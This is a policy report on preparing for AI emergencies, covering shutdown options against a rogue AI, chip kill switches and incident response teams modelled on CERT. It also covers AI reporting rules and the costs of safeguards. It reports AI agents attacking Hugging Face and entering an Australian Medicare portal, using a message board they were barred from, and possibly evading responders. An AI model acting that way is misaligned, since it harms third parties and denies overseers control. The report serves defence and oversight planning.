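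Hardware attestation would let the chip itself provide the evidence. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a statement about its identity and software. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip. The time the chip takes to answer a server's challenge also limits how far away it can be. If it answers within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Delaying the answer would only make the chip seem farther away, but someone who extracted the key could make it seem closer by answering from another machine nearer the server.

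Parts of a chip-based verification system exist. Some Nvidia chips can attest to their identity and software, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software for checking a chip's location. A system that rival governments would trust is much further away, since each would suspect the other of tampering with the chips or hiding a flaw in the design. For now, verification would have to rely on records, inspections and power use.

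### Drastic measures against an AI that has spread

A rogue AI that runs only in data centres is technically fairly simple to turn off, but Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examined three ways a government might respond to a rogue AI: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area, trying to shut down the global internet, or releasing a specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue one. The paper found none of them reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). The pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet is so decentralised that a complete shutdown would be nearly impossible. The tool AI could be a hunter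 that deletes the rogue AI or a "digital vermin" that competes with it for computing power. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was chasing.

The reasoning behind this assessment fits a simple formula. A shutdown is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, e is the chance that the shutdown works, H is the harm it would prevent and C is its cost. The figures in this table are invented.

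| Shutdown | Cost (C) | Harm prevented (H) | Chance it works (e) | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $2 million | $1 billion | 90% | 0.2% |
| All large data centres in a country, for a week | $20 billion | $1 trillion | 80% | 2.5% |
| The global internet | $10 trillion | $50 trillion | 20% | 100% |

A company can stop a training run on a faint suspicion, but a government would need to be certain before it shut down the internet, and it might never be certain in time. Money is therefore probably better spent on stopping a model from spreading than on planning for these last resorts. Barnett and colleagues suggest identity checks at cloud and financial companies, to make it harder for a rogue AI to rent computers, and testing systems beforehand to find and repair weaknesses. Gruetzemacher also suggests making food, medicine and power supplies more robust,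 which would lower C and make officials more willing to act.

### The case against built-in switches

False alarms do more damage when shutdowns are automatic, because nobody checks the alarms first. Automatic shutdowns can also cause the panic they are meant to prevent. China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it four days later, after investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Gruetzemacher accepts that automatic switches are generally unsuitable for the largest shutdowns. An automatic stop is easy to justify for a single training run, because a false alarm wastes only a few hours of work.

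If a shutdown switch is designed to fail safe, an attacker who breaks it can turn off every service that depends on the model. States might also use sabotage to hold back a rival. Barnett and Scher describe a situation in which each country keeps its AI projects modest because others threaten to wreck them. This requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. A data centre that met SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, would also keep rival governments out, which would remove the threat.

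Governments could also misuse the power. A state that can turn off any data centre could silence a company that criticised it, and one that controls switches in exported chips could use them to pressure foreign customers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controls imposed after dangerous AI has spread would be far more intrusive. This risk is smaller if a shutdown order needs more than one institution's approval and expires unless renewed.

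Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states would find a way to use them. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. In 1994 a researcher showed that users could get around the government's access. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, because foreign customers would avoid chips that the US government could turn off.

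The objection applies most strongly to a remote switch that the chip's owner cannot see or control, and much less to a switch in the data centre that the owner's staff operate under a legal order. The inspections and shipping records that work today require no changes to the chips. Governments could build a national shutdown capability on these measures while the argument about chip design continues. An agreement between rivals that allowed some computing to continue would be harder to verify, because power readings and inspections can't reliably show what the remaining chips are doing.

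## Standing incident response teams, from CERT to AI

An incident response team is a standing group that takes the first report of an incident, works out what is happening and warns other organisations at risk. Computer security has had such teams since 1988, and AI companies and governments are now setting up similar ones.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, began spreading across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mainly for American researchers. The Morris worm copied itself from machine to machine without help from users. It destroyed no files, but it slowed the computers it reached so much that many became useless. Press accounts put the number infected at about 6,000. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), that figure reportedly came from applying an estimated 10% infection rate at the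 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

Programmers at several universities took the worm apart, and by late on 3 November a group at Berkeley had posted repairs for both software flaws it used. The repairs were ready in little more than a day, and the main delay was in getting them to people. Users who spotted the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected themselves from the network, which protected them but also cut them off from news of the repairs. Researchers at Los Alamos received conflicting advice and had nobody on site who could judge it. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected.

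Two computer scientists at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had led the response for 72 hours by checking fixes and passing them between universities. Six days later they sent the agency's head a memo proposing a team on duty around the clock. On 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared, DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA could move this fast partly because it already sponsored the university's Software Engineering Institute, which housed the team.

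CERT began with five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes just over four people working 40 hours a week each, so five was close to the minimum. When it announced the team, DARPA (1988) explained that no single organisation could keep enough experts in house for so many kinds of computer. CERT's job was to find the right experts elsewhere and connect them with the people who needed help.

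### What a response team does

Someone who finds a software flaw or suffers a break-in reports it to the team in confidence. The team's analysts check that the problem is real and work out which products it affects. They then share the technical details privately with the makers of those products and set a publication date. CERT normally publishes a warning 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix is ready, though it can move the date in unusual cases. The warning describes the flaw, the affected products and the remedy.

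The deadline balances two risks. If the team publishes a flaw at once, attackers learn about it before anyone can fix it, but if the team waits for every company to be ready, a slow company can leave its customers exposed indefinitely. More than a month after the Morris worm, several companies had reportedly still not supplied repairs. They had some excuse, since one manufacturer told GAO that each fix required about 12 versions for its different machines and could cost millions of dollars to distribute.

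Uncoordinated fixes cause trouble because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Berkeley released a fix for a flaw in a file-transfer program in October 1988, but other suppliers of similar software did not. Over the next two months, intruders used the flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Livermore had fixed its Berkeley machines and was waiting for another supplier's fix. Mitre had fixed many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. If a coordinator had persuaded all the suppliers to release their fixes on the same day, this would probably have protected Livermore, but it would not have protected Mitre.

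### From one team to a network

DARPA intended CERT as a prototype that other communities could copy. The US Department of Energy's team started work on 1 February 1989, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which housed it. In October 1989 a second worm showed that the growing number of teams struggled to coordinate across languages, time zones and technical conventions. In response, they formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990, according to the forum.

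FIRST's growth roughly indicates how widely the model has spread. The figures below come from *FIRST*, a presentation by CERT staff member Houle (2007); Communications of the ACM; FIRST (2017); and the trade publication SecurityBrief.

| Year | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 188 | 41 |
| Mid-2010s | 313 | 68 |
| 2017 | 387 | 83 |
| 2026 | More than 850 | 118 |

Members include national teams and teams inside companies, universities and police forces. In 2003 the US government modeled a national team, US-CERT, on CERT. By the mid-2010s US-CERT had 240 people and a budget of $100 million, or about $420,000 per person. The original team in Pittsburgh had 250 people and $70 million, or about $280,000 per person, with most of the money coming from the US government. The Pittsburgh figure overstates the cost of a plain response desk, because by then the team spent most of its effort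 on research, training and preparation. The Pittsburgh team still brings the national teams together every year. Their 2026 meeting emphasized incident response in the age of AI, according to *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference of FIRST* (2026), from Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency.

### Why people reported to CERT

CERT sold no software and regulated nobody, so a company could report an embarrassing break-in without helping a competitor or inviting a fine. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, said the aim was to create a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public. He also thought the spread of separate teams was a success, because nobody would have trusted a single team enough.

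That trust was personal at first. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) draws on interviews with 17 early leaders of the field in the United States, Europe and Asia. It describes a small community whose members knew each other, and which struggled in the mid-1990s when companies and consultants arrived whom nobody could vouch for. The responders built more formal arrangements, including training, accreditation and shared software for exchanging data. Some of these became global, while others stayed regional because people trusted those they worked near and relied on regional institutions for support. Personal trust never disappeared entirely. In 2017, a team that wanted to join FIRST still needed two existing members to sponsor it.

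The teams also had constant practice. By its own count, CERT handled 132 incidents in 1989 and more than 137,000 in 2003, nearly all of them small. Staff who deal with minor break-ins every week keep their contact lists current and stay familiar with their procedures, much as workers in a vaccine factory stay in practice through regular production. A handbook from the late 1990s advised new teams that a recruit's willingness to follow procedures mattered far more than technical experience.

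### Weaknesses of the model

CERT could make recommendations, but it could not force victims to report break-ins, companies to write fixes, or customers to install them. GAO found that some system managers put off fixes because they did the job part-time, feared that new software would contain new errors, or would have had to pay for it. A publication deadline puts pressure on companies to write fixes but does little to get customers to install them.

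Its neutrality also had limits. A 2016 US court order confirmed that the FBI had used a subpoena to obtain data from the Software Engineering Institute's research on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Anyone who reports to a government-funded body has to consider that other parts of the government may get the information.

DARPA expected to fund CERT for three to five years, until others saw its value and took over the funding, but the US government was still paying most of its costs a quarter of a century later. Other parts of the system also depend on US government money. In April 2025 Mitre, which runs the public catalogue of known software flaws, warned that its government contract would run out the next day. The government extended it at the last moment.

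### AI response bodies in operation

The Software Engineering Institute announced an AI Security Incident Response Team in November 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team analyses and responds to security incidents involving AI and leads research on how to handle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a group that set out to coordinate the wider community's response, as CERT had. The team shares CERT's strengths and its lack of authority, since AI developers can choose not to contact it.

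Governments have had a little practice at responding to AI incidents. In 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for a rehearsal at a Microsoft office in Virginia, SecurityWeek reported. CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for sharing information.

Newer rules, which Zhang and colleagues compare, go further than CERT could by setting deadlines for AI developers to report incidents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will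 require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI. They define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and give steps for each phase from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules so far mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sets out a conceptual framework but does not create a response team.

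Two more channels exist mainly as announcements. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security, which would pass warnings about AI security threats between operators of critical infrastructure. The design is familiar, since banks have run such a centre since 1999, but the funding is less certain. In September 2025 the US government stopped paying for a similar centre for state and local authorities. On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, with the next exchange between the two governments due by November. To work in an emergency, the channel would need named people on duty at both ends and an agreed definition of an incident.

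| Body or rule | What it provides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber teams and FIRST | Reports, warnings and contacts for computer incidents of all kinds | Operating |
| Carnegie Mellon's AI team | Analysis and coordination for AI security incidents | Operating since 2023, no power to compel |
| EU code of practice | Reports within two or five days for the gravest incidents | Operating for companies that sign |
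| California's law | Reports within 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's law | Reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| China's guidelines | Severity levels and response steps for AI services | Published as guidance |
| US AI information-sharing centre | Warnings between operators of critical infrastructure | Proposed in July 2025 |
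| US–China incident channel | Direct contact between the two governments | Announced in September 2026 |

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found wide gaps in cross-border information exchange and joint exercises. Its method would miss confidential arrangements, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

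### Two timing tests from 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of how much time a standing team could save. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

A response team could have privately sent traces of the intrusion to every developer that was testing agents on hacking tasks, and asked each to search its records. If that search took a day and Hugging Face had gone to the team on 13 July, OpenAI could have had its answer on 14 July, six days sooner than it did. If the team had heard only on 16 July, the answer could have come three days sooner. An earlier answer would not have stopped the attack, which was already over, but it would have allowed the agents to be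 contained sooner, before they could try something else.

This estimate assumes that someone suspected an AI agent and that OpenAI searched in the right place. OpenAI was also better placed than any outsider to notice, because the agents came from its own evaluation. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have. Better monitoring inside the company could have saved all nine days and perhaps prevented the attack.

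A team could also have warned others sooner. METR and Redwood Research published their independent accounts on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. Thorough investigations take time, but CERT's practice of sending a short warning first and the full analysis later would suit such a case.

The second incident went unreported for much longer. An AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The time a response team could have saved depends on when the developer noticed the entry. If it noticed at once, a 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have required a report by 21 June, 81 days earlier. If it found the entry only while searching old records in early September, the rule would have barely shortened the delay.

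Australia already had a national cyber agency that takes reports at all hours, so there was somewhere to send the warning. The existing rules might not have helped, because they direct reports to authorities in Europe, California or New York, which would then have had to alert Australia. FIRST's network of contacts exists to pass on such warnings, but the regulators who receive AI reports would need to be connected to it.

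Compulsory reporting has a drawback that CERT avoided. A developer that reports to its regulator may be handing over evidence against itself, so its lawyers will want to check every sentence and may read the definition of an incident narrowly. American aviation deals with this by having one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. AI could use a similar split, with developers legally required to report serious incidents to a regulator and able to report smaller ones confidentially to a neutral team.

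### How AI incidents differ from software flaws

Software companies can usually fix a flaw by changing a little code and sending customers the new version. An AI model has no line of code to correct in this way. Developers can often repair a filter within days, but a deeper weakness may take months, and they cannot update public copies of a model. CERT's 45-day deadline for publishing a flaw works because a repair is usually possible in that time. If a jailbreak cannot be fixed by then, publishing the details would mostly help attackers, so an AI response team would probably have to tell defenders what to watch for and withhold the method.

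AI incidents also differ in who holds the evidence. The Morris worm left a copy of itself on every computer it infected, so programmers at MIT, Berkeley and the University of Utah could all study it at once without permission. When an AI agent causes harm, the victim sees only the effects, while the developer holds the model, its instructions and the record of its actions. Outsiders can investigate only if the developer gives them access, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack. An AI response team therefore needs agreements before an incident on who may see the records, how soon and under what confidentiality terms. Negotiating these during an emergency would waste days, as CEPI found when it tried to send blood samples across borders during the Bundibugyo outbreak.

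An incident may also continue without human direction. The Morris worm did so, but it followed fixed instructions, so one repair worked everywhere. An AI agent can try another route if the first is blocked, and it might read a public warning about itself, so responders would need a communication channel it cannot access. After the Morris worm, the US standards agency prepared for a simpler version of this problem by setting up a computer system that people could use if internet email failed.

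### Plans for loss of control

The most serious case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's AI speeds up its own development until nobody can direct it. Some employees are worried, but they do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Users in 1988 also did not know whom to contact. The paper proposes a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, a government unit to forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers, auditors working inside AI companies, and regular drills.

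More detailed plans followed in 2025. Gruetzemacher summarises two from RAND. Somani and colleagues cover how organisations can prepare to work together in an emergency, and Boudreaux and colleagues cover the institutions a government would need first. Gruetzemacher considers a playbook from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the most specific of the earlier plans. His own 2026 framework follows the standard sequence for computer incidents, from detection and verification through response to recovery, and sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic the response must be.

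| Class | Response | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, or isolating systems within a single data centre | Usually the developer alone |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting parts of the network | Governments together with cloud and network companies |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | The highest political authority, with very strong evidence |

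A standing team would do most of its work in Class 0, where it would get the practice that CERT got from small break-ins. In Class 1 and Class 2 the decision belongs to governments, and the team's main contribution would be a trusted judgement on whether the alarm is real. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that a response should still work when they are poor. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but those are the stages where the Hugging Face response lost its time.

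A response team would also have a role after the shutdown. Gruetzemacher distinguishes between containing an AI, which stops the damage from growing, and neutralising it, which makes it safe to reconnect what the responders cut off. He suggests bringing data centres back first in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. A developer losing money every hour would be a poor judge of when those checks are good enough, as would a government under pressure to restore hospitals and payments. A neutral team could make the judgement if it already had access to the developer's records and had rehearsed the checks on a harmless incident.

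## Which AI safeguards to build first, and at what cost

Most governments and companies won't pay for every safeguard at once, so they have to choose which to build first. A response team can start work within weeks, while the most secure data centres take years to build and cost billions. Some useful defences also lie outside the AI companies, such as DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each customer and sequence before shipping. Someone who got dangerous instructions from a chatbot would then still struggle to buy the DNA they needed.

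*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long it would take to develop tools for checking whether countries keep an AI agreement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) gives prices for several public programmes. Its lead writers work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants Congress to fund these programmes. Nobody has measured how fast most safeguards decay or how much harm their misuse would do, so the table gives judgements for both.

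| Safeguard | Build time | Threats covered | Decay | Yearly cost, with source and date | Harm if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | About 3 months if most of the work exists; repairs take 1–10 days | Misuse of closed models, one danger at a time | Fast, as attackers find new jailbreaks | Unknown; the newest design may add under 1% to computing, going by Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Blocks legitimate research |
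| Weight security | Weeks for software changes, many years for the highest level | Theft of models | Slow for buildings, faster for chips and staff checks | Unknown; SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Nevo | Hides a company's work from scrutiny |
| Shutdown capability | Days to weeks for one company, unknown for a country | Accidents and loss of control, on machines that responders can reach | Fast, because each new copy makes the register out of date | Unknown; OpenAI put monitoring at about 20% extra computing in 2026 | Cuts off essential services |
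| Verification tools | Inspections at once; 1–3 years to retrofit chips; 2–5 years for new chips | Secret breaches of an agreement | Moderate, as training methods change | Unknown; one cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, Fist and colleagues, August 2026 | Lets inspectors steal secrets |
| Incident response team | Days to weeks | Almost any incident, once it has begun | Slow if the team has regular work | Unknown for AI; US-CERT had $100 million in the mid-2010s | Leaks confidential reports |
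| DNA-synthesis screening | Unknown | Biological attacks that use ordered DNA | Moderate, as attackers redesign sequences | Unknown | Exposes unpublished research |
| Pathogen early warning | Unknown, but it extends existing networks | Natural and engineered outbreaks | Slow if laboratories use it daily | $80 million, Fist and colleagues, August 2026 | Exposes health data |

Most of the costs are unknown, partly because companies do not publish what they spend. The total here covers only public programmes that have a price. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year and recommends 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per person, close to what US-CERT spent per person. Pathogen early warning would add $80 million a year, and a response team the size of US-CERT another $100 million. The three would cost $264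 million a year, or $1.32 billion over five years.

CEPI says it needs $3.6 billion for its 2027–2031 strategy. The three programmes would cost about 37% of that. CEPI's plan would not pay for reserving factories on the scale a pandemic requires, and the AI total leaves out weight security. If SL5 data centres cost $20 billion, the low end of Nevo's estimate, they would cost more than five times as much as CEPI's plan.

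### What the capability-planning pilot found

Cost can help decide which safeguards to build first, and so can how often a government would need each capability. Mengesha and colleagues tested frequency of need in their August 2026 pilot by rating government capabilities against a library of 28 AI crisis scenarios. A capability here means an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system already in use.

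The scenarios were chosen for variety rather than likelihood. The cyberattack scenarios varied in whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. These three factors give eight combinations, and the plan was to find a scenario for each. A careless choice of scenarios can distort the result. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

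For each scenario-capability pair, a rater judged whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scored the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply its own decision rule to the ratings. One rule counts only capabilities whose side effects are limited to money and effort, and another counts only indispensable capabilities in scenarios that threaten human survival.

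Coordination, meaning mobilising institutions and acting with other countries, ranked first under nearly every rule, but containment ranked first when only decisive capabilities counted. Containment also mattered most in the worst cases, as the only capabilities needed in existential scenarios but not in global catastrophes were for containing computing hardware, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

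Coordination is therefore often useful but rarely enough on its own, and it is cheap to prepare. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. Britain already assesses 23 national response capabilities, but no body is responsible for working out what each department would have to do in an AI crisis.

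Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, needing up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If each of the 12 works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 work is 28% (0.9^12). For a 90% chance overall, each would have to work about 99% of the time. In 62% of the loss-of-control pairings, the response needed a capability that a government could not improvise during the crisis, compared with 36% for cyberattacks.

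The ratings are weak evidence. Four members of the research team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, so changing one rating would move a capability's worst-case score by 14 percentage points. In the pilot, a capability also counts as indispensable if other indispensable measures depend on it, so one chain of linked steps can be counted several times. This may inflate the figure of 12, although some of the 52 unrated capabilities could be indispensable too.

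The coordination result is the most believable because real emergencies support it. After the Morris worm, warnings travelled more slowly than repairs, and in the Bundibugyo outbreak CEPI lost time negotiating agreements to move samples. The pilot provides much less evidence on how to divide a budget. It does not consider costs in detail or cover when a government should start building.

### Whether elaborate verification hardware can wait

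The order in which to build safeguards is most disputed for verification tools. *The scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier*, a September 2026 essay, argues that many specialists are working on tools that could wait. It imagines a US president who suddenly decides to act because AI may soon escape human control. It compares this situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, rather than to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

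In this scenario, the government spends two to four weeks arranging an interim deal with the AI companies and China. The deal allows about three months to work out a lasting one. Officials would have no time to learn to trust new technology, so they would rely on spies, satellites, inspectors and export records.

The essay also predicts a large increase in resources once the interim deal begins. It estimates that fewer than 100 people now work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and that the number could grow a hundredfold or even a thousandfold. Its model is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Secure chips and cryptographic proofs of how a company trained its model could therefore wait. Before the deal begins, the essay recommends that specialists prepare tools that would work on the first day, such as inspection procedures, records of chip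 sales and satellite monitoring of heat, and that someone draft the memo for the president's first meeting.

The case against waiting is that some tasks take years however much money is available. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. The processor's sealed case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Making new chips with stronger security, and enough of them to replace the old stock, would take two to five years. Chips that can run a finished model but not train one would take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to mass-produce. Even the fastest of these would take at least a year, while the interim deal provides only three months.

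Other researchers also expect long build times. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an assessment that rules enforced by chips are possible in principle but may take several years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) classified 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty, including usage meters and off-switches on chips, were still in research and development.

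A hypothetical example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose a verification tool needs 400 person-years of work that people can divide among themselves, followed by 18 months of manufacturing and testing that nobody can speed up. A team of 50 would finish the divisible work in eight years and have the tool ready after nine and a half. A team of 5,000 would finish it in about a month but would still need the 18 months. The essay is right that a crisis would speed up most of the work, but manufacturing and testing would then account for nearly all of the response time.

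Operation Warp Speed supports this reading, because its money paid for trials and factories but could not have replaced the years of research that let Moderna design its vaccine in two days.

The best choice also depends on what the agreement would allow. Simple methods are enough to verify a full pause, but not a ban on only the most dangerous training. Fist and colleagues warn that without better tools, a policy of slowing AI down could turn into a full pause. People who would accept that outcome have less reason to build the hardware early than people who want AI services to continue.

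Nobody knows when the crisis will come, so it makes sense to fund both the simple tools and the hardware. Hardware started today would not be ready within a year, so only the simple tools would help in a crisis that soon. But if the crisis came in five years, a government that had prepared only those tools would have missed the chance to build the hardware. Fist and colleagues recommend roughly this mix, with intelligence agencies improving their own monitoring of foreign data centres while a consortium of government, industry and charities develops better tools.

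A simple limit on data transfer between groups of chips might satisfy both sides. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other while giving the group only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors would have to monitor the equipment but would not need to see any code. The limits might also block image generation, and better methods for training over slow links would make the limits less effective.

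### An order based on the critical path

The same reasoning applies to the other safeguards. A government or company should start early on tasks that more money cannot speed up later, as long as the early step is cheap. Recording chip sales is a good example, because unrecorded sales become harder to trace each year and both sides of the dispute support recording them. Groundwork for SL5 data centres, such as vetting staff, should also start early.

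Companies that have done this groundwork can wait until the danger is clearer to pay the full cost of SL5 buildings. Classifiers are cheap enough to build and test in full before a model needs them. Response teams should start soon because they need months of practice on small incidents before they are useful in a large one.

Biological defences should also be among the first safeguards built. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers mostly lack information, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment, which AI does much less to provide. They acknowledge that experiments up to mid-2025 did not find that AI significantly helped novices trying to make biological weapons. Pathogen early warning would be worth considering even if that remained true, because it also detects natural outbreaks. The case for DNA-synthesis screening depends more on the risk of deliberate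 attacks, but its main drawback is probably delay for legitimate customers.

### How far the vaccine comparison holds

Lucera (2026), who directs strategy at CEPI, points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* that the 100-day clock starts only after someone has detected and characterised the threat. For AI, characterising the threat may be the slowest and most disputed step. Laboratories anywhere can confirm a virus's sequence, but no equivalent test shows that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

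Developers can act before they are sure, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their filters, but uncertain evidence is a poor basis for closing every large data centre in a country. For expensive measures, governments need to agree on tests in advance because, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn, officials cannot create standards and evaluation procedures at the last minute. Vaccine developers have a milder version of the same problem, since Bundibugyo virus probably spread for three months before anyone identified it.

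Attackers also adapt on purpose, unlike a virus, which mutates at random. Someone who knows how a filter works can search for gaps in it, and someone blocked by one DNA supplier can try another that does not screen. Developers can retrain a filter after each new attack, but this is an ongoing cost that a one-off grant would not cover.

Verification tools would benefit from practice against real opponents. Fist and colleagues propose a competition in which teams receive small computing clusters and sign mock agreements about how to use them. The organisers would pay teams that cheated without being caught and teams that proved others had cheated. This would test the tools much as a yearly test batch tests a factory.

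Vaccine companies also compete, but CEPI can fund several of them and ask for access in return. No comparable body funds AI safeguards. A developer has little reason to give its filters to a rival, and Mengesha and colleagues doubt that a company answerable to shareholders can bear the cost of acting alone. Filters are fairly easy to share, since Anthropic has published its method for building them. Weight security depends on secure buildings and trained staff, which are much harder to share, so common standards would improve it more than a common stock of tools.

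The comparison with vaccines is weakest on incentives, because a ready safeguard, unlike a vaccine library, may lead to earlier danger by encouraging a company to release a model sooner. Suppose a filter would stop 80% of the harm a model would cause in a year. If the filter is ready, the company releases the model now and 20% of the harm occurs. If it is not ready, the company either waits a year, which prevents that year's harm, or releases the model without the filter and causes all of it. Having the filter ready reduces the expected harm if the chance that the company would otherwise release the model without it is above 20%.

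Competition probably pushes that chance above 20% for some companies, though perhaps not for the most careful. A weaker filter would need a higher chance, such as 50% if it stopped only half the harm. Independent tests before release would help, because a company that overrated its own filter could do more damage than one that had no filter and waited.

### Who pays now and who might

Developers currently pay for most filters, weight security and monitoring, and decide for themselves how much is enough. They have some commercial reason to spend, because a stolen model or a public disaster would hurt their business, but much less reason to pay for tools that would let governments slow them down. Fist and colleagues describe verification as a field of barely 50 people by some optimistic measures, below the essay's figure of fewer than 100.

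Public money is the most obvious alternative. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that a draft US bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, slightly more than the Institute for Progress requested. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill would also establish independent audits of AI companies. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton calls on the British government to develop verification tools and the diplomatic influence that would come with them.

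Charities could move faster than governments. *The scramble* suggests that the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Institute offer prizes for ready-to-use monitoring tools. Fist and colleagues also favour prizes, and would have AI companies lend the chips for testing. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so borrowed chips would remove a real obstacle. However, China would also have to trust the tools, and it might be hard to persuade if American AI companies had funded them.

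A pooled fund like CEPI could reduce that problem, because several governments would share control as well as costs, but raising the money would be difficult. CEPI has existed since 2017 and helped respond to a pandemic that killed millions of people, yet it has secured only $1.1 billion of the $3.6 billion it needs. Supporters of an AI fund would have no comparable disaster to cite.

Some safeguards don't need such a fund. Filters and weight security protect a company's own product, so a regulator could require them as a condition of release and leave the company to pay. DNA-synthesis screening could work the same way if the rule covered every supplier, with suppliers passing the cost on to customers. Pathogen early warning and verification tools benefit everyone, including people who never use AI, so no company can charge for most of their value, and they are the most likely to go unbuilt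 without public money.
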